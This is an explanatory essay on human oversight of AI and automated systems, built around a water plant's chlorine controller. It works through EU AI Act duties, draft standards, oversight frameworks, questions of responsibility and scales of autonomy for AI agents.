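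One machine can use both defaults. The chlorine controller can keep adjusting doses within its operating limit without approval, but wait for a person's approval before raising that limit, whoever requests it.

A system can also fall back to a lower level of automation, where people can intervene in fine detail. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) consider power grids, railways and air traffic control in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They want the system to fall back in this way when a fault occurs while an AI has full control.

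That makes sense for one machine, but it gives people more work when they may already be overloaded. Suppose a plant in fallback needs 5 minutes of attention in every 15 instead of every 30. Fan-out drops from six to three (10 ÷ 5 + 1), so a guardian who looks after five plants can't keep up if they all fall back at once. The simpler mode therefore has to run safely without her for a while, as the water plant's backup controller does.

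### When no person can react in time

Sometimes the harm would occur before anyone could respond, whichever default applies. An earlier warning may solve this. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a proposed assistant for power-grid operators that warns them in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This can help only if the problem lowers the assistant's confidence and the alert comes promptly, which it did not in Tempe.

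Engineers can also slow the machine down. A stuck valve that raises the chlorine by 0.25 a minute leaves the guardian too little time, but a narrower dosing pipe could limit the rise to 0.1 a minute and make the alarm at 2.8 early enough again. The plant would then also respond more slowly when it needs more chlorine. On the evening of the fire, going from 1.0 to 2.0 would have taken at least 10 minutes. With software, a delay can give the guardian more time. If a company holds an AI agent's outgoing emails for 10 minutes, someone can still cancel them.

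If slowing the machine would defeat its purpose, a simpler device has to act first, as the water plant's monitor does, and then let people decide what to do next. If a machine can do irreversible harm within seconds and no simple device can recognise the harm in advance, a guardian on shift can't prevent it. The person in command should then make the machine unable to take the action that could cause the harm, or not run the machine at all.

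## How law and standards write the role down

The water plant wrote its own limits and protocol, and its managers could rewrite them next month. If the chlorine controller counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, part of the guardian's job becomes a legal duty, which the Act splits between the supplier that builds the controller and the company that employs the guardian.

### What the supplier has to make possible

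Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces the whole article in a guide to human oversight. The provider has to enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
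- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article sets no reaction time, detection rate or staffing level. It requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. At the plant, the supplier could program the controller to refuse any target above 2.5 milligrams per litre, but only the employer can make sure the guardian has no second site to watch.

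The wording on automation bias is weak. A provider could arguably satisfy it with a warning in the manual, which is unlikely to keep anyone alert after fifty false alarms in a week.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver can therefore cover some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

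### What the employer has to provide

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarised the duty this way at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

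At the water plant, competence means knowing why doubling the water flow weakens disinfection. Training would include setting the dose by hand in a simulated storm. The guardian has authority if she can close the outlet valve at three in the morning without phoning anyone. Support could include a deputy who answers the alarm, and a manager who doesn't hold a precautionary shutdown against her.

German law creates a named post, the "technical supervisor" of driverless vehicles, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the overseer can be an employee who uses the system at work or a third party. People who use AI privately have no duty to oversee it. She leaves open what should happen when a product has no deployer, as with a smart toy, and how anyone can oversee more autonomous agents.

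Dividing the role between two companies is difficult in practice because the supplier doesn't know how the plant staffs its night shift, and the plant's managers don't know how the controller behaves. A supplier may test its stop button with an engineer sitting at the screen, but the guardian may be walking back from the pump room when she needs to use it. She could have too little time to act even if both companies did their parts properly. The supplier's instructions should therefore state how quickly the guardian must act, and the plant should run a drill to check that she can do so in that time.

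### The dates after the Omnibus

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. National Law Review includes critical infrastructure in this group, so this is the date for the water plant if its controller is high-risk at all.
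- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The plant therefore can't put off all of the guardian's training until the end of 2027.

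### Draft standards

Data Protection Report also notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish its work. Someone has to turn "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can check, and Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

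The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The table of contents that DIN has published covers many of the guardian's problems. Under risk management, the headings include risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft then has three categories of measure:

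- retrospective review
- alert-triggered intervention
- continuous monitoring.

The plant already uses all three, in the ordinary sense of those words, through its quarterly log inspection, its alarm at 2.8 and its guardian at the screen. Further headings cover testing for automation bias and the powers to disregard, override, reverse and move to a safe state.

The headings give the subjects but not the requirements. A section headed "Reaction timeframe" might set a number of seconds, give a formula, or only require a written estimate. DIN sells the full text from €105.20. In Britain, people could read the draft and comment on it through BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, which shows four comments.

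The German comment period ends less than 14 months before 2 December 2027. In that time the committee has to deal with the comments and agree a final text, the EU has to cite it, and suppliers have to redesign their products. A supplier that waits for the final standard could easily run out of time.

DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, as a draft, with comments due by 16 February 2026. The standard's title describes it as "guidance", and an international standard doesn't by itself give a provider the legal presumption that comes with a European one. It may matter more to companies outside the EU.

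### Spain's guide and the approval of every action

AESIA developed its non-binding guide through Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out compliance with advice from officials. The revision of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update the guide once that amendment passed. The guide also refers to an earlier plan for the European standard, in which Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

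AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes so that an organisation can see whether its overseers notice them. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This rule is sensible for an insulin dose that somebody might inject. But people who know they are in a test may pay more attention than they do at work. The water plant's simulated faults avoid both problems, because they appear on the live screen and never affect the plant's dosing.

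AESIA's advice on when a person should review a system's actions is harder to accept. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It discourages "on the loop" oversight, which it defines as review after the action, because some harm is difficult to reverse. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor approves each dose before the patient receives it.

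*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems. A California legislative proposal would require human approval before an AI acts in critical infrastructure, according to *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin).

At the water plant, this advice would require the 480 approvals a shift that nobody could do well for long. A ranking based on risk alone ignores how fast systems act. A dangerous process that changes every minute needs machine-enforced limits and a person who is free to look at the whole plant. Article 14 allows this because it requires measures that suit the system but doesn't require a person to approve each output.

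### Three layers of oversight

The law describes one overseer and one system. Gaube and colleagues offer a fuller description, which grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar. They separate the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch that work and intervene. Each layer has a task, some technology, some people and an organisation around them. They then divide oversight into three kinds:

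- Real-time oversight stops or corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks, and leads to changes such as retraining the AI or redesigning the task. A developer might notice that the AI's accuracy is drifting.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

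All three follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. An overseer can also pass a problem to another layer. If the radiologist keeps correcting the same mistake, she can report it to the developers, who can remove the cause.

In this framework, an overseer can intervene only if they are capable of acting and the action is feasible. Capability requires authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Feasibility depends on the action's cost, the effort it takes and the harm a wrong intervention could do. For example, a guardian with the legal authority to cut off a town's water may be unwilling to do so, knowing that a false alarm would cost the company €30,000.

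### The template at the water plant

Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a template for organisations to fill in. In the plant's task layer, the task is to disinfect river water without leaving a harmful amount of chlorine in it. The AI system resets the dose every minute, and its known limitation is that it ignores the flow of water. Technicians keep the tanks and pumps working. The organisation puts one guardian on each shift and is under pressure to save chemicals.

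The oversight layer takes more thought:

| Entry | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Guardian on shift | Process engineer | Compliance officer |
| Goal | Keep badly dosed water inside the plant | Keep the controller and the alarm point suited to the river and the staffing | Keep the use of the controller within the law and its approved purpose |
| Technology | Screen and alarm | Charts of pump speed, flow and alarm counts | Dosing log and list of permissions |
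| Monitors | Continuously | Weekly | Quarterly, and after complaints |
| Assesses | Whether the reading is real, and how long remains before 4.0 | Whether a trend is heading for a limit | Whether present use matches the approval |
| Decides by | The 7-minute protocol | Set thresholds, such as a pump speed of 60 per cent | A written checklist |
| Intervenes by | Disconnecting the controller or closing the outlet valve | Repairing equipment, or changing the controller or alarm point | Suspending a permission or the controller |

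The slow pump leak described earlier shows why the frequency of reviews matters. The leak took 12 days to drive the pump to full speed. Even if it starts just after a weekly review, the engineer sees the pump running at 75 per cent at the next one, five days before it reaches full speed. A monthly review could miss the leak until the chlorine had fallen.

Filling in the table also exposes gaps in the plant's plans. The night staff were able to raise the alarm setting to 3.2 because nobody owned it, and in the table it belongs to the engineer alone. The real-time column is empty whenever the guardian sets the dose by hand, so the plant needs to name the technician on duty as her replacement.

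Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Teams with expertise in each field filled it in, which shows that the template is usable, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

### Two overseers in a hiring system

In the hiring case, an AI scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes each applicant's answers and rates the person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent, using a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language isn't English. A good candidate with a cheap microphone and a foreign accent could therefore get a low score.

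A hiring manager oversees individual applications, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician watches the overall statistics, including measures of fairness across groups. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue.

The risk mentioned earlier, that responsibility would diffuse between two official overseers, became apparent when Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for a hypothetical example. No actual employer had suffered from it.

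The completed template suggests how the diffusion could happen. It leaves all the overseers to decide when to intervene, using their training, duties and discretion, and sets no threshold at which any of them must act. Suppose the scores of non-native speakers fall by five points. The hiring manager sees only individual applicants and may assume that the technician is watching the average. The technician sees the fall but can leave the compliance officers to judge whether it is unfair. The compliance officers look at reported problems, and nobody has reported this one. Requiring the technician to report, for instance, any gap above three points within a day would solve much of the problem.

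The hiring manager also has a conflict of interest. She uses the system to choose whom to interview, oversees its scores, and answers to a group leader for finishing quickly. Every score she sets aside means another interview she has to assess herself.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A template can record that somebody holds the role without establishing that she can perform it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out what an effective overseer needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Langer and colleagues summarise the conditions as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions:

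- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does and what follows from it. The guardian lacks it if the disconnect switch is across town.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. She lacks it if her screen hides the flow of water.
- Self-control means being able to act on her own judgement. Exhaustion can take it away.
- Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role. A guardian who earns a bonus for saving chemicals may not have them.

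The rules in Articles 14 and 26 on stopping the system, interpreting its output, training and authority cover a guardian's power and knowledge fairly well. The phrase "necessary support" is vague but might include relief for a tired guardian. Neither article mentions a guardian's motives, so an employer could presumably train her well and give her full authority, but pay her more for using it less.

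Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, the things that let her prevent harm also make it fair to hold her responsible for it, so an employer who withholds them can't fairly blame her when harm occurs.

This gives the plant a way to decide who is responsible for a bad dose. If the alarm sounded and the screen was clear, but the guardian ignored them to watch a film, she is responsible. If the sensor had stuck at a normal reading, she had no way to know the dose was bad, and whoever let the alarm and the monitor share one sensor is responsible. If she answered late because the manager had given her a second site, the manager bears most of the responsibility.

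Meeting the four conditions set by Sterz and colleagues may not be equivalent to overseeing effectively. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A rested, informed and well-meaning guardian with a working switch may still miss one fault in five because her attention lapses. By that measure, she could be ineffective despite meeting all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues could reply that her access to the facts wasn't sufficient if she kept missing faults. But then nobody could tell in advance whether she met the conditions, so the plant would still have to test her performance.

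### The moral crumple zone

Organisations don't always assign blame carefully. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a common pattern in which the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where people had only limited control over what the automation did.

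Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, applies the idea to the safety driver in Tempe, who faced a criminal charge while Uber reached a civil settlement. He also describes social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

AESIA's guide shows that the pattern can enter official advice. One passage gives final responsibility to the people in charge at the provider and the organisation using the system. The passage on automation bias instead treats final responsibility as inherent in the people who interact with the system, and a company looking for someone to blame would probably quote that passage.

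Elish's argument gives investigators a reason to look beyond the last person who could have acted, but operators can still be at fault. Most people would expect better of the Tempe driver, even in a badly designed job. Blaming Uber more also doesn't require blaming the driver less, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be split between them.

Htin wants to move more of the legal burden through the law of negligence. Some American courts use a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

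B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. At the water plant, faults that the shared sensor hides reach the risk boundary about once every four years, so P is 0.25 a year. If each bad dose costs €50,000, then

0.25 × 50,000 = €12,500 a year

A second sensor might cost €3,000 a year, so the company is negligent if it doesn't install one. The guardian's screen looks normal during these faults, so she can't prevent them however hard she watches. Her burden is therefore unlimited, and under the formula she isn't negligent.

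Htin proposes three sets of duties. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can actually do and train them for the machine's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to monitor systems in use and report failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a standard risk management process.

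This would protect operators better than the present arrangement does. The weak point is the defence, because Htin would let compliance with any widely recognised standard count as initial evidence of reasonable care. A developer with complete paperwork and a poor product could then shift the loss again, this time onto the victims.

### Tracing an outcome to a person

The tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed along with the tracking condition, is a more demanding test of whether someone can fairly answer for a system. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

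A plant can fail even when every post is filled. Suppose an engineer at the supplier knows that the controller ignores the flow of water, but she thinks of her work as writing general-purpose software and has never heard of this town. The guardian knows that the town will blame her for bad water, but nobody has told her that the controller ignores the flow. Neither meets the condition, because it requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

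The training that Article 26 requires could solve this by giving the guardian the engineer's knowledge. The supplier could also name an engineer who is responsible for how the controller behaves at each plant. The second solution is better for faults that take expertise to understand, because a training course can't give a guardian a software engineer's expertise.

The tracing condition also has a loophole, because one person can satisfy it by understanding the system and accepting responsibility. An employer could send the guardian on a course, have her sign a statement that she accepts responsibility, and leave the disconnect switch across town. She would understand the system and her liability but still couldn't prevent a bad dose. A company that uses the tracing condition has to check that the guardian has causal power as well. Otherwise it may document her responsibility more thoroughly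 and still leave her as a crumple zone, blamed for harm she couldn't prevent.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies cause harm because they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić) without fixing the algorithms' flaws. Having a person check a tool can let an agency adopt it when the public would otherwise reject it.

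Whether a rule does this depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that technicians at the water plant set the dose by hand and make two serious mistakes a year. The AI controller would produce five serious faults a year, and the regulator would refuse to allow it unattended. The company then appoints a guardian and gets permission. (This example leaves out the automatic monitor.) If the guardian stops a share c of the faults, the new arrangement lets through

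5 × (1 − c)

a year, which is better than two only if c is above 60 per cent. A guardian who stops half the faults lets through 2.5. She does useful work every week, and the town's water is worse than before, because her presence persuaded the regulator to accept the controller. If the company would have installed the controller anyway, the same guardian halves the number of bad doses.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act requires oversight in addition to other protections. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully use a guardian to excuse a faulty controller. This answers the objection in law, but in practice a regulator who sees a named overseer, a stop button and a training certificate may look less closely at the other requirements. AESIA's list of technical documentation for the oversight article alone has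 32 items, and a company could produce nearly all of them without measuring how many faults its overseers catch.

Another reply is that the evidence against human oversight varies with the task. People do badly when they have only a second to react or hundreds of similar requests to approve. A guardian with a clear alarm, several minutes and a simple switch is much more likely to succeed. Green's survey covers government algorithms, many of which support judgements about people, such as who gets a benefit or goes to prison. There the overseer often can't see whether a decision was wrong, whereas operators at the water plant can measure its chlorine within minutes. His argument is therefore weaker for the water plant than for the hiring system, though it still applies to both.

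Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard, without removing people. His proposal has two stages. First, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews that justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. This review takes place while refusing the system is still easy, whereas systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, involves monitoring a system that is already running.

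His first stage would suit the water plant well. Before connecting the controller, the company could test its guardians on 100 simulated faults. If they stopped 72 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 63 and 80 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent the controller has to beat. If they stopped 36 out of 50, the range would be roughly 58 to 83 per cent, which includes 60, so the company would need to test further.

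The second stage is slower and harder to justify for every pump controller in a country. Public reviewers can also approve a technical file they don't understand, much as a tired guardian approves a command, but they have more time than she does and can call on experts who don't work for the supplier. A water regulator could reserve full public review for new kinds of controller and check the test results for the others.

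An approval also describes the plant only as it was on the day of the test, so it should have an end date, as the controller's permissions do. It should lapse immediately if the company gives the guardian a second site.

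## How the role changes as machines become more autonomous

Suppose the AI controller at the water plant goes 300 shifts, or 100 days, without an incident. The manager now wants to leave the night shift unstaffed and have the alarm at 2.8 milligrams per litre ring the guardian's phone at home.

The machine would stay the same, but the guardian would have a different job. If she needs 20 minutes to reach the plant, her response takes 32 minutes instead of 12, and the latest safe value for the alarm becomes

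4.0 − (0.1 × 32) = 0.8

That is below the everyday target of 1.0, so her phone would ring all night. In practice, the independent monitor would guard the chlorine limit, and she would deal with any problems that remained when she arrived.

### Autonomy and capability

A system's capability, or how well it performs, does not settle how much autonomy it should have. The manager overlooks this in arguing that the controller has proved good enough to work alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The plant's backup controller follows one simple dosing rule, yet it runs the pump by itself.

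Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it works all day without supervision. A guardian can therefore restrict a machine by taking away tools or by requiring approval before it uses them.

Morris and colleagues argue in "Levels of AGI" (2023) that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people should choose. For example, a driving instructor would want a car that the learner has to drive, even if a perfect self-driving car were available. To rate progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), they therefore rate a system's performance and generality on one scale and its autonomy on another, which runs from no AI to a fully autonomous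 agent.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure agents, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These can show that an agent is able to finish a task alone, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for reviewing AI agents in a large company, makes this decision a separate step. Reviewers rate an agent's capability, and the rating informs the level of autonomy they allow but sets only the maximum. Pattern-recognition models, which are in the least capable class, can't go above the first level. This limit makes sense for software that might face many kinds of situations. Applied literally at the water plant, it could rule out the backup controller, which is safe to run on its own because its job is so simple.

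### The main scales

The best-known early scale of automation, which Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea vehicles remotely, has ten levels. Near the bottom, the computer offers the person options. In the middle, it acts if she approves, or gives her a limited time to object. At the top, it acts regardless of her input.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. On a calm night, the water plant automates all four. In a storm, the company could leave the sensors, the forecasting and the pump on automatic and have the guardian choose the dose. She would have to rely on readings and forecasts that she could not easily check.

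Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation for each function by first considering how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. An engineer who asks only whether the controller sets better doses than the guardian overlooks the effects on the guardian.

SAE International's driving levels are simpler, and much better known:

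- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help.
- Level 1: the car controls either its steering or its speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the car controls both, and the driver watches the road continuously.
- Level 3: the car drives, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car drives within its operational design domain and reaches a minimal risk condition without help.
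- Level 5: the car can drive anywhere that a person could.

The driver's job doesn't shrink steadily from one level to the next. At Level 2 she does less than at Level 1 but has to be just as attentive. At Level 3 she may stop watching the road but still has to take over within seconds, which people find difficult. The levels are also based on what the manufacturer designed the car to do, not on how well it drives. A slow shuttle on a single route can therefore be at a higher level (Level 4) than an excellent motorway system that the driver has to watch (Level 2).

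The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems help a person perceive or decide. EASA calls Level 2 human-AI teaming. At 2A, the system carries out tasks under the person's direction. At 2B, the two work towards a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as they go, so a pilot has to keep track of both the aircraft and the tasks the machine has taken on. Level 3 is advanced automation, which a person can override at 3A but not at 3B.

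Feng and colleagues name their five levels for AI agents after the user's role, while Morris and colleagues name theirs after the machine's role, so the same word can mean nearly opposite things. In the Morris scale, an AI "consultant" helps only when someone asks it to. In the Feng scale, the user is the consultant, and the agent leads the work and asks the user for advice.

Applied to the water plant, the five user roles would look like this:

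| Guardian's role | What she decides | What she watches | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every dose, with the controller's help when she asks for it | The river, the readings and the pump | Any suggestion, by ignoring it |
| Collaborator | Which doses she sets and which the controller sets | Her own work and the controller's | Any task, by taking it over |
| Consultant | How to answer the controller's questions, and what changes to request | The controller's plan and its progress | The work in progress, by pausing it, though she may be unable to take over |
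| Approver | Whether to allow listed actions, such as a higher target | Requests and alarms | Any action that needs her approval |
| Observer | Nothing during normal running | The activity log | The whole controller, with an emergency switch |

Feng and colleagues give the observer, in the bottom row, an off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme that rates the risk of agents built inside a company, adopts these levels but describes the observer as only able to monitor, so a designer who worked from that description might leave the off-switch out. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that waits for its user's approval may not be waiting for a person.

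The actual guardian's role at the plant spans more than one row. The controller sets routine doses without her, as it would if she were only an observer. But a person must approve any increase in its operating limit, and she can take over the dosing at any time.

### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for software security, deals with this mixture by rating individual actions instead of whole systems. It defines five levels: a person acts (L0); the machine advises (L1); the machine acts once a person approves the specific action (L2); the machine acts alone within bounds someone authorised beforehand (L3); or the machine acts and people find out afterwards, if at all (L4). The chlorine controller is at L3 for doses up to 2.5 milligrams per litre.

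Ghanem then divides the human role into three. The operator performs or approves individual actions, up to L2. The supervisor watches the machine at L3, can halt it in real time and later checks a sample of what it did. The accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 and L4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level. As autonomy rises, the operator's work disappears first and then the supervisor's, but someone must still be accountable for the decision to let the machine run.

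At the plant, the guardian is the supervisor. Ghanem wants the guardian to be organisationally independent of the team that runs the machine. The manager runs the plant and would save a salary by approving the proposal, so someone else should decide.

Ghanem gives the owner five criteria, and for the night shift they come out as follows:

- Consequence: severe, because badly dosed water could reach a whole town.
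- Reversibility: good for about half an hour, while the water is still in the tank, and poor after that.
- Time: a new dose takes effect every minute, so nobody can review each one properly.
- Verifiability: good, if a separate sensor checks the result.
- Exposure to attackers: low, unless someone connects the controller to the internet.

L4 requires low consequences as well as quick, automatic reversal, so the controller doesn't qualify. It can stay at L3, but only with a supervisor who can step in while something is going wrong. A guardian asleep 20 minutes away can't do that unless she can control the plant from home.

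Verifiability is limited by how independent the checker is of the machine. Ghanem proposes that testers measure this independence by comparing how often the checker misses the machine's own faults with how often it misses faults planted by someone else. If the checker misses 1 per cent of planted faults but 5 per cent of the machine's own, the ratio is 5, and the checker and machine tend to fail together. A shared sensor could easily cause this.

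The scheme is a proposal, and its main hypotheses still need testing. It also leaves the owner to define "low" and "high" for each criterion, so an owner who is keen to automate has a lot of freedom to choose definitions that favor automation.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law is more relaxed about the supervisor's attention. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let vehicles without a driver operate in approved areas, which corresponds roughly to SAE Level 4. The amendment created the post of technical supervisor, a person outside the driving seat who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres. The duties are narrow:

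- When the vehicle can't continue by itself and proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, the supervisor assesses the proposal and authorises it if it is safe.
- When the vehicle signals that it needs deactivating, the supervisor does so without delay.
- The supervisor evaluates the vehicle's reports about its own condition and takes any safety measures they call for.
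- If the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor contacts the passengers and takes steps to protect traffic.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the law requires the vehicle to reject it and bring itself to a safe stop.

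A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. This standard is demanding for a job that may consist mostly of routine tasks, such as approving detours around parked vans. It makes more sense for the rare call when a vehicle reports a fault that only an engineer would understand. The vehicle's keeper must also have liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

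The water plant's manager could use driverless vehicles as a precedent, since the plant's monitor and backup controller can also reach a safe state without the guardian. The comparison works for a chlorine overdose but not for the chemical spill upstream, because a driverless vehicle has to recognise by itself when it needs to stop, and the plant's sensors can't detect the spill.

### What experienced users do

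No statute of this kind sets the level of autonomy for AI coding agents, and programmers largely choose it themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent.

The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who have had around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action (being "in the loop") and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed (being "on the loop").

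The figures don't establish that experienced users supervise more closely, though that is plausible. If new users' turns lasted one minute on average and experienced users' turns lasted two, new users would interrupt 5 times in 100 minutes of work and experienced users 4.5 times. Many interruptions also have little to do with risk. About a third supply missing context or corrections, 17 per cent happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happen because users already have what they need. The study doesn't measure how many interruptions prevented harm. It covers one company's product, and Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for interrupting.

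Among requests made through Anthropic's developer interface, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. A guardian whose attention followed the risk would probably be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. In Claude Code, the agent partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. On the hardest tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it, so the guardian depends partly on the machine's ability to recognise its own uncertainty.

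The same study supports the distinction between autonomy and capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone were driving this growth, one would expect jumps when Anthropic released new models, but the growth was smooth. Habit, trust and more ambitious projects probably explain some of it.

### When a system may move up a level

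A record of safe operation is a better basis for leaving a water plant unattended than trust that grows by habit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, proposes using such a record. Its levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a person monitors the laboratory continuously. At Level 3, the laboratory runs alone within strict limits while a person stands by, which is roughly what the plant's manager wants. A system may move from Level 2 to Level 3 only after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", to support the claim that it is safe.

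The plant has 300 such shifts. Suppose the controller made no serious fault in any of them. If its true chance of a fault is 1 per cent a shift, the probability of a record this clean is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. A controller with a higher fault rate would be even less likely to manage it. The record therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation for any faultless record is

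upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

The plant has 1,095 shifts a year, so a rate of one per cent would mean almost 11 serious faults a year, and the record doesn't rule that out. The earlier examples assumed five. A controller with five faults a year would have about a one in four chance of getting through 300 shifts without one. To show that the rate is below five a year, the plant would need about 655 shifts without a serious fault, which would take just over seven months.

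The result also depends on what counts as a run. If each dose counts as one, the controller completes 300 runs in five hours. If all 300 are faultless, the chance of a bad dose is below 1 per cent, which still allows up to 100 bad doses a week.

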